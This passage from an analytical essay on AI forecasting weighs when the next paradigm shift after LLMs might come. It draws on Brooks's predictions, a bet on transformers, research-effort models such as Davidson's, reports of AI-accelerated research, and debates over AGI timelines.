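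In his 2022 review, Brooks was gloomy about his prediction. The candidates he could see were transformers, foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) and unsupervised learning, all of which he considered derivatives of deep learning. He wrote that if nothing else came, he would be terribly disappointed and would probably have to give himself a bad grade.

In his January 2024 review, Brooks wrote that the next big thing had clearly arrived by March 2023, that it was LLMs, and that the key paper dated from 2017, as he had predicted. He admitted that he was "a little lucky" with the years and luckier still with the paper. A year earlier, he had thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which Marcus favours. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he answered "No and yes" to the question of whether he had seen LLMs coming. He had expected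 something big, but had no idea it would be LLMs. Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he retired the tables and did not change his verdict.

His score depends on which part of the prediction counts. LLMs were generally agreed to be the next big thing in 2023, but they are deep learning systems, and he had predicted something beyond deep learning. By the standard he set in 2022, he should have given himself the bad grade. He was grading his own prediction, and once everyone was talking about ChatGPT, it was easy to read his 2018 wording generously.

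If Brooks did succeed, we can work out how impressive that was by assuming that shifts occur at a constant rate. Let *x* be the chance that five years pass without a shift. For the next shift to fall in Brooks's window, none can occur from 2018 to 2022, and at least one must occur in the following five years. The chance of that is *x*(1 − *x*), which is at most 25% whatever the rate.

That is some evidence that an experienced observer can do better than a constant rate, though a single success at those odds could easily be luck. Brooks's forecasting is also hard for anyone else to repeat. He says he found a common thread in all the next big things and "their time constants", but he doesn't give the constants in his reviews. He says his estimates draw on 42 years of watching the field.

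Brooks forecast when people would agree on a shift, and he correctly allowed for the years between a paper and its recognition, which most lists leave out. By his dating, the transformer took about six years to be recognized.

Brooks has since made a forecast about a much deeper change, the replacement of the type of artificial neuron used in today's networks, which he says was established by 1960. He predicts that by the start of 2036 researchers will have several candidates for something well beyond it but no clear winner. This is consistent with Lindy's law, under which a design that has lasted 66 years has an 87% chance of lasting ten more.

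### The bet on the transformer

Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* describes a bet between two machine learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, on whether "a Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it will, and Rush bet that it won't.

With less than three months left, Frankle is very likely to win. In 2023 the writer Gwern found that none of the many proposed variants had displaced the standard transformer in more than a few niches. In May 2026, TheSequence's *How State Space Models Went from Curiosity to Serious Transformer Competitor* (2026) described one rival, the state-space model, as suddenly competitive after years of quiet improvement. It also called the transformer the only architecture that had mattered for eight years. The companies behind the leading models publish little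 about their designs, so outsiders can't be certain, but there is no sign that any of them has abandoned attention.

Attention compares every word in a passage with the others, so doubling the length of the passage roughly quadruples the computation. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a proof that this growth is a mathematical limit, not just a result of poor engineering. Attention's rivals try to avoid it. A state-space model, for example, reads the passage in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the length only doubles the computation, but the summary may lose details that attention could look up.

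Hybrid models combine attention with a state-space design such as Mamba. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere, 2025) reports that attention-Mamba hybrids can balance quality and efficiency well, particularly on long texts. The research institute Ai2 compared hybrids with attention-only models word by word, because an average error over a whole text hides where they differ. It found signs that hybrids do better on open-class words, such as nouns and verbs, perhaps because they keep better track of a changing situation.

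Hybrids also make the bet harder to judge, since the proposition doesn't define "Transformer-like". Another market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, counts a model as a transformer if information passes between words mainly through attention layers, including "linear" forms of attention that need less computation. Under this rule, Jamba, a commercial hybrid from the Israeli company AI21, fails because only one layer in eight uses attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, also a commercial hybrid, passes because it uses ordinary attention in one layer in four and a linear variant in the others. Even this rule isn't clear-cut, because some researchers have shown that state-space models can be written as a form of linear attention. On the broadest reading, almost any plausible successor would be "Transformer-like", and Rush could hardly have won.

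That ambiguity may explain why two groups of forecasters disagreed. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) stood at 98%, with 19 forecasters. Manifold's market, where people trade with play money, was at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The chance of a new shift was too small to justify even the 64%. Using the recent list, the formula gives about a 9% chance of any shift between that April and the deadline, and a new architecture would also have had to take over most benchmarks in that time.

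In October 2024, 13 Metaculus forecasters gave the transformer a 72% chance of remaining dominant until 2027. Based on the strict list, the chance of no transformer-sized shift before then was 89%, and the forecast later rose well above that. One question is weak evidence, but the forecasters at first expected change sooner than the record warranted, much as Wentworth had when extrapolating from the 2012 and 2017 dates.

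A win for Frankle would still be weak evidence about whether other kinds of paradigm shift are coming, because the bet is only about architecture. One trader on Manifold gave up a position against the transformer after deciding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on training by reinforcement learning. OpenAI released o1 while the bet was running, and the release made no difference to either side.

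## Whether growing research effort shortens the wait

The unknown-rate formula treats every year since 1986 alike. Far more people work on AI now than when Rumelhart's group published its backpropagation paper, or even when Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, so researchers now run more experiments each year and have more chances to find a new method. If breakthroughs come from searching for new methods, a forecaster should perhaps measure the wait in researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years.

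Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the coming decades could contain a large share of all the effort ever made to build transformative AI, because people have been trying for only a few decades and investment is growing quickly. If they had been trying and failing for thousands of years, the next few decades would probably not bring success. By the same reasoning, a paradigm shift should come sooner if the next ten years include more research than the last forty.

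### How fast the field has grown

Nobody has a continuous count of AI researchers going back to 1986. The usual substitutes are counts of papers and authors, which give very different growth rates.

The broadest counts show the slowest growth. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers 139 journals and 41 conferences from 1990 to 2021. Journal papers rose 18-fold over that period, or about 10% a year, and conference papers rose eightfold, or about 7% a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts English-language AI publications of all kinds, which rose from roughly 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. That is about 9% a year, though growth in 2024 was only 6.3%.

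The leading conferences have grown much faster. Five of them published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). That is growth of 26% a year, though the 2014 figure is a little low because one of the five didn't meet that year.

Author counts measure research effort better than paper counts. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) counted everyone who posted a computer science paper on arXiv, where researchers share papers before formal publication. The count rose from about 156,000 in 2021 to 309,000 in 2025, or 19% a year, and the AI categories grew faster than the rest. But arXiv counts overstate the field's growth, because existing researchers have also started posting there. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of computer science papers on arXiv grew 12.3-fold, while formal publications in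 the DBLP database only doubled. More than half of the 2021 authors posted nothing in 2025, so many of the people counted are only temporary contributors.

Funding and computing power have grown faster still. The Decoder reports that private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025. Much of that, however, pays for chips, buildings and sales staff. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022.

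As an illustration, the calculations below use a growth rate of 15% a year, which lies between the slow measures and the fast ones. At that rate, compounded continuously, this year's research effort is about 400 times that of 1986 and eight times that of 2012.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists have found that research productivity is falling, which works against a shorter wait. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as growth divided by the number of researchers. For example, keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip about every two years, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity in the semiconductor industry falls by about 6.8% a year. Bloom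 and his colleagues found rising effort and falling productivity in every industry, product and group of firms they looked at.

In the Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander considers the objection that researchers have already made the easiest discoveries, which would make the next paradigm harder to find than the last. He replies that fields also gain researchers over time, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant.

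Moore's law fits his claim well, since the doubling time stayed about the same while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. But the example favors his claim, because chip companies had a schedule to meet and there is none for paradigm shifts. The companies planned their products around doubling every two years, so they may have hired as many people as it took to keep to that schedule.

Suppose the field's yearly research effort grows at a steady rate *g* and every gap lasts *G* years. Each year of a gap then contains e^(*gG*) times as much effort as the matching year of the previous gap, so the whole gap contains e^(*gG*) times as much effort as the one before. For the two forces to cancel and gaps to stay constant, each shift must therefore take e^(*gG*) times as much research as the last. At 15% growth a year and the inclusive list's mean gap of 9.5 years, that factor is about 4.2.

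If each shift requires *c* times as much research effort as the last, the gap between shifts settles at ln(*c*)/*g* years, where *g* is the field's annual growth rate. The field's size does not affect this eventual gap. If *c* is 4.2 and growth slows from 15% to 6% a year, the gap eventually lengthens from about 9.5 years to about 24, even though the field is still growing.

Alexander expects the next shift to come sooner than Lindy's law predicts, partly because AI has gained researchers faster than any science before it. But AI has been growing quickly for a long time, and that growth helped produce the past gaps. For growth to shorten the next gap, the field would have to grow faster than it used to, and author counts don't show this. In Li and colleagues' figures, the number of computer science authors on arXiv grew by about 23% a year from the early 2010s to the mid-2020s, compared with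 19% in the four years to 2025. Computing power is a better candidate for acceleration, as is research by AI systems, which Alexander also mentions.

### Davidson's three kinds of trial

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, examines how much a forecast changes when time is measured by research effort instead of calendar years. It forecasts AGI rather than a new paradigm. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort goes into AI each year and whether AGI has arrived. He treats each unit of effort as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and all the trials so far have failed.

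Davidson first treated each calendar year as one trial. Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance of AGI between the end of 2020 and 2036, but it assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year, which he considered far too high. He preferred a first-year probability of 1 in 300, after comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies that serious fields have tried to build. With his other settings, this is the same as adding 299 imaginary years of failure to the 64 real ones. The chance of success in the next 16 years is then 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4%.

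His second kind of trial was a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. To compare AI with an ordinary field, Davidson took 4.3% a year as normal growth, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. For AI he used 11%, based on counts of papers, though his sources ranged from 3% to 21%. AI therefore gets about 2.6 trials in the time an ordinary field gets one. The 16 future years become 41 trials and the 64 past years become 164, so the probability is 41/(299 + 164 + 41), or 8%. The probability only doubles, even though there are 2.6 times as many future trials, because the extra past trials were also failures.

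His third kind was a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest system to date. To compare computing power with people, Davidson used an OpenAI finding that better algorithms had led to a 44-fold cut in the computation needed for a given result on ImageNet over seven years. That cut is about 5.5 halvings, and total researcher-years had roughly doubled over the same period, so he took one doubling of research to be worth about five doublings of computing power. This gave around 10%. He raised it to 15%, mostly by putting half the weight on a later starting date, around 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable.

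| What counts as a trial | Sceptical start | Central estimate | Optimistic start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

All the figures are probabilities of AGI by 2036. Changing the clock moves the central estimate by a factor of two to four, while changing the first-trial probability moves the calendar row by a factor of nine. Davidson's weighted estimate was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. Epoch AI staff who rated five forecasting models gave his an average weight of 0.28, the highest of the models that rely only on broad historical patterns.

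Davidson's inputs are out of date. In his cautious scenario, the largest training run would cost $100 million in 2036, but by January 2025 Amodei was describing plans to spend hundreds of millions on the reinforcement learning stage alone. More of Davidson's computing trials have therefore happened than he expected, but they count as failures so far, so they change his forecast less than it might seem.

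For paradigm shifts, the important choice is to define a trial as a percentage increase in total researcher-years. If the number of researchers grows at a steady percentage rate, that total grows by the same percentage every year, so every calendar year contains the same number of trials and Davidson's second clock runs at the same speed as the calendar.

Davidson justified the percentage with a model from the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors. Let *A* be the level of technology and *L* the number of researchers. In the model, *A* rises each year by an amount proportional to *L* × *A*^φ, where φ (phi) measures how far past discoveries help or hinder new ones. When φ is below 1 and *L* grows at rate *g*, technology settles into growth at a rate of *g*/(1 − φ). Davidson then assumed that each 1% rise in *A* has the same chance of producing AGI. Replacing AGI with a paradigm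 shift in this model gives Alexander's constant gaps. That result rests partly on the assumption of equal chances, and nothing in the record shows that a 1% improvement in 1990 was as likely to lead to a shift as a 1% improvement now.

### Testing the effort clock

A bolder effort clock gives every researcher-year the same chance of producing a shift, whether in 1986 or 2026, which would mean that ideas don't get harder to find.

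The unknown-rate formula also works if *T* and *t* are amounts of research. If one unit is the research done in 1986 and effort grows by 15% a year, the field has done about 2,680 units since then and will do another 1,530 in the three years to 2029. The inclusive list has four shifts after its starting date, so the chance of at least one more by 2029 is 1 − (2,680/4,210)⁴, or 84%, compared with 25% when *T* and *t* are measured in years. The median wait falls from eight years to 14 months. On the strict list, the three-year chance rises from 13% to 59%. If effort had grown by only 8% a year, which is closer to the growth in broad counts of papers, the three-year chance on the inclusive list would still be 63%.

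We can check these numbers against the past. If every researcher-year is equally likely to produce a shift, the four shifts should be spread evenly over the total research effort. The table shows where they fall.

| Shift | Share of the 40 years that had passed | Share of the research that had been done | Research since the previous shift, in 1986 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, 1989 | 8% | 0.1% | 4 |
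| Deep learning revival, 2012 | 65% | 12% | 320 |
| Transformers, 2017 | 78% | 26% | 370 |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 95% | 74% | 1,300 |

If shifts arrived in proportion to research effort, about half of them should fall in the last 4.6 years, which contain half of all the research since 1986. Only one of the four does. This is weak evidence against the assumption, because four coin tosses produce one head or none almost a third of the time. The 1989 shift is much stronger evidence, because it came within the first 0.1% of the research. If the assumption were true, the chance of any of the four shifts coming that early would be about one in 180.

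The four dates are about eight times as likely if breakthroughs follow calendar time as if they follow the effort clock. Someone who initially gave the two clocks equal weight should now give the effort clock about 11%, which brings the chance of another breakthrough within three years to 31%, not far above the calendar figure.

But this depends heavily on whether we count LeCun's 1989 network for reading zip codes, which most computer vision researchers ignored for over twenty years. Without it, the remaining three dates fit the effort clock about five times better than the calendar, and the same calculation gives a 65% chance of a shift by 2029. If we instead add the LSTM (1997) and Hinton's layer-by-layer training (2006) to the inclusive list, the calendar fits several hundred times better. A longer list is a better test, and there is a reasonable case for including both, so the evidence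 favours the calendar.

The last column of the table gives a rough check on the condition for constant gaps, which is that the research needed for a shift should rise by a factor of about 4.2 at each step. It rises by a factor of 84, then hardly at all, then by a factor of 3.5. The research needed has clearly increased, as Bloom and his co-authors would expect, but not in a regular pattern that a forecaster could extend. The field has also done about 700 units of research since o1, nearly twice what it took to get from AlexNet to the transformer, without producing an agreed successor.

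A model that gives every unit of computing power an equal chance of producing a shift fails more obviously. With capacity growing 3.3 times a year, half of all computation would fall in the last seven months, and so should half of the shifts. A forecast based on computing power has to count it in orders of magnitude, as Besiroglu did with his list of abilities.

### Duplicated work and the crowd around scaling

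Researcher-years aren't equal, partly because people repeat each other's work. Werbos, Parker and Rumelhart's group all arrived at backpropagation separately, and DeepSeek's R1 essentially replicated o1. With more people in the field, more of them are probably trying the same thing in the same month. Economists allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. If the power is one half, a hundred times as many researchers do only ten times as much useful searching, and 15% growth in researchers produces 7.5% growth in useful searching. The effort clock's three-year chance then drops from 84% to 61%.

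Secrecy probably makes duplication worse, because rivals who want to know how a model works have to rediscover it themselves when its developer doesn't release the training code. Stanford HAI listed 95 notable AI models of 2025. Companies made 87 of them, and developers released 80 without their training code.

Counting authors also overstates how much new ones contribute. Newcomers made up two-thirds of the people posting computer science papers on arXiv in 2025, but when Li and colleagues split the credit for each paper among its authors, the average newcomer received about a third as much credit as someone who had also posted in 2021. Much of the growth in headcount comes from people who played a small part in one paper by a large team.

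The other reason is that most of the new effort may not go into searching for new methods. A person who spends the year making a transformer train 5% faster counts as a full researcher-year. Suppose, as an invented example, half of the field was looking for new basic methods in 1986 and one person in twenty is today. The search has then grown 40-fold, or about 9% a year, while the field grew 400-fold.

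The publication record only partly supports the worry that researchers are crowding into the same topics. Stanford HAI classed about 34,000 of 2024's 258,000 AI papers as work on generative AI, and thousands more dealt with logic, knowledge-based systems or evolutionary computation. Academics wrote most of these papers, so they are evidently still working on many other topics. Large experiments are much more concentrated, since OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95 notable models and universities on their own released one. Researchers also seem to change topics together. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which covers five big conferences from 2017 to 2025, argues that the field's topics change in sudden jumps.

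Work on scaling can also lead to new methods. OpenAI developed o1 while it was building ever larger language models, and reasoning would have been of little use without them. If Erdil is right that most important innovations need large experiments to discover, the many researchers working on scaling are well placed to find new methods. Someone who agrees with LeCun that LLMs are a dead end should give those researchers much less weight, and can infer little from the field's growth about when a replacement for LLMs will come.

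### Research done by AI

AI systems now do part of the research themselves, which could make effort grow faster than it used to. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code to run finished models, and OpenAI says people remain central. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

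Her view rests on METR's outside investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If both figures are roughly right, progress only doubled in speed while individual productivity rose twelvefold, as one would expect if ideas are getting harder to find or experiments have to wait for chips. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and these estimates came from informal polls.

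The case that research has not sped up much has weakened in the past few months but hasn't disappeared. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed apart from a single jump, although he never found that argument convincing.

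If paradigm shifts sped up as much as Anthropic's test scores, three years would count as nearly six, and the 25% chance of a shift by 2029 estimated from calendar time would rise to about 42%. A speedup of 1.4 times would raise it to 33%. Both estimates are probably too high, because METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, where an agent can keep trying and check its score each time. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. A new basic method often scores worse than the old one at first, as neural networks did for years, so agents that try to maximise test scores could easily discard it.

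## Whether new methods arrive when old ones stall, and how soon they matter

A new method that does worse than the old one at first may get little attention until the old one stops improving. If most shifts happen that way, the gaps between breakthroughs mainly measure how long each old method kept improving, and a forecaster can't use them to judge how hard the next method will be to find. The forecaster also has to allow for the time between when a method is invented and when it changes what AI systems can do.

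### New paradigms on demand

Alexander makes this case near the end of the Astral Codex Ten post, in five steps:

1. In the past, new paradigms were useful because they let scaling continue after the old paradigm had stopped turning extra scale into results efficiently.
2. LLMs still turn scale into results.
3. While they do, nobody needs a new paradigm, and the leading companies won't risk pursuing one.
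4. If LLMs hit a wall, the companies will spend a few confused months trying out proposals they already have until one works.
5. Scaling will then carry on from where it stopped.

He concludes that the best way to forecast AI progress is to extend the trend in LLMs, even for someone who thinks LLMs can't reach AGI.

If Alexander is right about scaling, the nine years since the transformer show only that transformers have kept improving. Lindy's law would then give an even chance that they will keep improving for at least nine more, but it wouldn't forecast how the search for a replacement will go. Alexander offers his Lindy estimates to answer sceptics on their own terms, so he doesn't have to accept both those estimates and his argument about scaling. But a forecaster who accepts that argument should stop using the gaps between breakthroughs to measure how fast researchers make discoveries.

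The argument depends mostly on the claim that a usable proposal will already exist when the companies need it. If they won't risk money on alternatives while LLMs keep improving, fewer people will have developed an alternative far enough to try. Yarrow Bouchard, a sceptic of early AGI, made this complaint on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum in 2025. Bouchard cited a remark by Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, that it is hard to get funding for fundamental AI research, and added that someone who has already written the key paper probably can't get the money to pursue it. LeCun's startup, founded to replace LLMs, is still a rare exception.

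The late 1980s are evidence against expecting only a few months of confusion when a method stalls. The market for expert systems began to collapse in 1987, a year after Rumelhart's group published its backpropagation paper and two years before LeCun trained his zip code network. Neural networks, the eventual successor, already existed, but most of the field neglected them for more than two decades. Alexander could reply that the computers of the time were far too slow, which is probably true. If so, the old method's failure wasn't enough for the new one to take over, and the timing depended on faster computers.

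### Whether the old methods had stalled

Image recognition in 2012 fits Alexander's account best. The winning ImageNet entries in 2010 and 2011 missed the right label in five guesses 28% and 26% of the time, and AlexNet's closest rival in 2012, which still used hand-designed features, did no better than the 2011 winner. Scores on the standard test for finding objects within a picture had also plateaued for a few years, according to *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2014). The paper's method, built on a convolutional network, beat the previous best score by more than 30% in relative terms.

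People with a better method have an obvious reason to say the old ones have stalled, but here the contest results support the claim. This stall differed from the one Alexander describes, though. Researchers had run short of good features to design by hand. They had not been using more and more computing power on those features, so there was no long period of scaling for the new method to continue.

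Language processing in 2017 doesn't fit the pattern of new methods arriving when old ones stall, because LSTMs were still improving with scale when the transformer arrived. Late in 2016 Google began moving its translation service to an LSTM system that, in its own tests, made about 60% fewer errors than the system it replaced. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu then found, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, that the error of LSTM language models fell along a smooth curve as the training data grew. Their paper came out half a year after Google published the transformer. Google's team promoted the transformer for producing better translations with a small fraction of the training computation.

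LSTMs might have stalled later. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that LSTMs matched transformers on words near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones. But researchers had already adopted the transformer by then because it was better, without waiting for LSTMs to stall.

The evidence for 2024 is mixed. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) cites Sutskever's view that the benefits of scaling up pretraining have plateaued, along with reports that staff at companies such as OpenAI were disappointed with their models' progress. If so, OpenAI released o1 at about the time Alexander's argument would predict. But it had begun work on reasoning much earlier. In May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI researchers published *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which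 showed that a model trained on people's judgments of each step in a mathematical solution picked out correct solutions better than one trained only on whether the final answer was right. OpenAI was therefore funding the research behind its next method while it was still getting excellent results from scale, and it continued pretraining afterwards.

Alexander's account describes one of the three shifts well. In the other two, researchers were looking for something better while the old method still worked, and the five- and seven-year gaps that ended in 2017 and 2024 are some evidence of how long that search takes.

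### The change from LSTMs to transformers

Alexander also expects a new paradigm to improve at the same rate as the old one. Thane Ruthenis, who writes on the forum LessWrong, expects a far more abrupt change. In *A Bear Case* (2025), he predicts that LLMs will level off short of AGI, that somebody will find the missing breakthrough at an unknown date, probably in the 2030s, and that by default everyone will be dead within a year of that breakthrough.

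Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, objected in the comments that past changes of method hardly show up in the record of progress. His evidence was perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. According to Kwa, a graph of perplexity over time has no jump where transformers came in. At most the slope changes, and that could be an artifact, because the graph switches to a different way of measuring at about that point.

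Kwa made a rough estimate from a graph by Epoch AI, where the slope of the line through the best LSTM results up to 2016 changed by a factor of less than two afterwards. A breakthrough that led to disaster within a year, after eight years of little progress, would have to speed up progress about eightfold. If AGI arrives around 2033 and needs a big innovation, he thinks it more likely that the innovation comes in 2027, overtakes transformers in 2029 and speeds up progress by 1.5 to 2 times.

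The graph probably uses the data from Epoch's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models on two standard collections of text from 2012 to 2023, a period that covers both LSTMs and transformers. The study found that the computing power needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two other recent estimates, which imply halving times of six and seven and a half months.

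Kwa's claim is read off a chart and covers only text prediction. It is still a useful check, because the transformer is the shift people most often use for comparison. A forecaster who expects the next shift to be about as large should expect progress to be up to twice as fast afterwards, so eight years of progress at the old rate would take at least four.

Small improvements can also add up to as much as a paradigm shift. Another comment in the thread mentions a public competition to train a small LLM as fast as possible, in which 21 innovations cut the training time 15-fold. Each made training about 14% faster on average, and none would appear on a list of paradigm shifts.

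Ruthenis accepts that performance may improve smoothly but denies that methods do. He compares LLMs to horses. Cars replaced horses but weren't developed from them, and he expects AGI to come from a line of research that is now out of favour. He guesses that the performance curve still looks continuous because a new approach starts out very bad, people tinker with prototypes, and it goes on sale as soon as it is slightly better than the old one. If he is right, his prediction of disaster within a year is harder to defend, since a breakthrough that starts out barely better than its rivals gives some warning. Smooth curves don't support Alexander's other claim, though, because they show only the successors that arrived and can't be used to predict how long the next one will take.

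### Whether data or computing power sets the timing

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, his answer to the website Edge's annual question for 2016, the computer scientist and investor Alexander Wissner-Gross offered a different explanation of the gaps. For six celebrated advances in AI, he looked up when researchers first proposed the main algorithm and when the main dataset became available.

| Advance | Main algorithm | Main dataset | Years from algorithm | Years from dataset |
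|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 1984 | 1991 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 1983 | 1991 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 1988 | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 1991 | 2010 | 20 | 1 |
| Google's image classifier GoogLeNet, 2014 | 1989 | 2010 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 1992 | 2013 | 23 | 2 |

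Past AI breakthroughs came on average about 18 years after the algorithm they used was proposed, but less than three years after the dataset they used became available. Wissner-Gross suggested that a shortage of good data might be holding AI back more than a shortage of algorithms. If so, the next method has probably already been published, and the gaps between past breakthroughs measure how long people took to assemble the right data.

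The comparison favours datasets because it dates each algorithm to an early version but each dataset to roughly the version the winning system used. Watson's documents, for example, came largely from Wikipedia, which started in 2001. Using that date instead of the 2010 update would raise the average gap for datasets from 2.7 years to 4.2. Computers also became much faster over all six periods, so a 20-year gap between an algorithm and a breakthrough could have been due to slow hardware. GPT-3 reverses the order. It appeared six years after the attention mechanism but more than a decade after Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplied most of its training text, began collecting pages.

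In June 2025 Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argued in *Foom & Doom 1* that LLMs won't become AGI and that a small group will probably find a simpler, more brain-like learning algorithm. One commenter replied that this should be a relief, because without the success of LLMs the commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years. Neuroscientists, the commenter argued, have studied the brain for a long time without finding its core algorithm.

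A second commenter answered with an argument that doesn't depend on LLMs. They estimated that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime. Buying that much computation cost around $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 five years later, a fall of roughly a third each year. Researchers can now afford many experiments on this scale, and if AGI becomes possible when such experiments are cheap, the next decade is a likely time for it. The first commenter asked why the right comparison was a lifetime and not the whole of evolution, which used vastly more computation. The second gave both some weight, but less to evolution because it is so inefficient, and put the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20% if the current wave of progress fizzles.

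The 20% is an estimate of *b*, the chance of AGI by a given date if scaling isn't enough. Combined with the invented figure used earlier, an 80% chance of AGI by 2035 if scaling works, it gives an overall chance of 50% for someone who gives scaling a 50% chance of being enough, and 26% for a sceptic who gives it only 10%. The record of past gaps puts the chance of a shift within ten years between 36% and 66%, which is compatible with the 20% if many such shifts wouldn't lead to AGI within the decade.

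If computing power determines when breakthroughs come, the years before about 2030 matter more than those after. A commenter under *A Bear Case* expects spending on ever larger training runs to reach its limits around then, after which computing power would grow only as fast as chips improve. LLM progress might then slow because nobody could afford larger runs, even if the method still improved with scale. A new paradigm couldn't restore the old pace by itself, as Alexander expects it to, unless it needed much less computing power.

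### From invention to effect

OpenAI released ChatGPT five years and five months after Google's team published the transformer. Alexander acknowledges the delay but thinks companies spent most of it scaling up, which they have already done. If somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, he expects that any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

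The history of OpenAI's models only partly supports him. The first GPT, in June 2018, had 117 million weights, and GPT-3, in May 2020, had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. The field reached that size three years after the transformer. In the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, OpenAI also trained models on computer code, worked out how to use human feedback and found a kind of product the public wanted. A large data centre wouldn't have removed the need for that work, and a new paradigm could easily need similar work.

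Delays are shorter for methods that researchers can add to existing models. o1 came less than three years after chain-of-thought prompting, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. If the next paradigm is an addition to LLMs, such as a way to keep learning after training, Alexander's optimism is reasonable. A design as different as LeCun's could use the same buildings and many of the same chips, but its developers would have to train it from scratch and learn what makes it work.

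### The dispute over seven years

Bouchard put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1%, partly because even a new paradigm found soon would be extremely unlikely to get from conception to a working AGI within seven years.

Byrnes replied that an approach known in 2018 from little more than a paper or two had, within seven years, attracted hundreds of billions of dollars and 40,000 papers. Over the same period, AI went from failing a school science test to solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most people in 2018 would have called this extremely unlikely. He thought a new paradigm could develop even faster, because researchers now have more computing power, better software and many more experts in running programs across thousands of chips.

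Bouchard answered that the example works against Byrnes. Seven years after GPT-1, LLMs were still not AGI, and most people who expect them to get there thought it would take another two to seven years, for a total of nine to fourteen. Byrnes doesn't think LLMs lead to AGI, though the reply is fair to someone who does. He was arguing only that seven years is plausible, that a probability below 10% needs reasons, and that he would start near 50%. Bouchard conceded that his figure was an intuition from watching the field, and offered other comparisons. Backpropagation took about 41 years to get from Linnainmaa's thesis to AlexNet, and in 2024 LeCun said the programme he had set out in 2022 would need at least a decade and probably much more.

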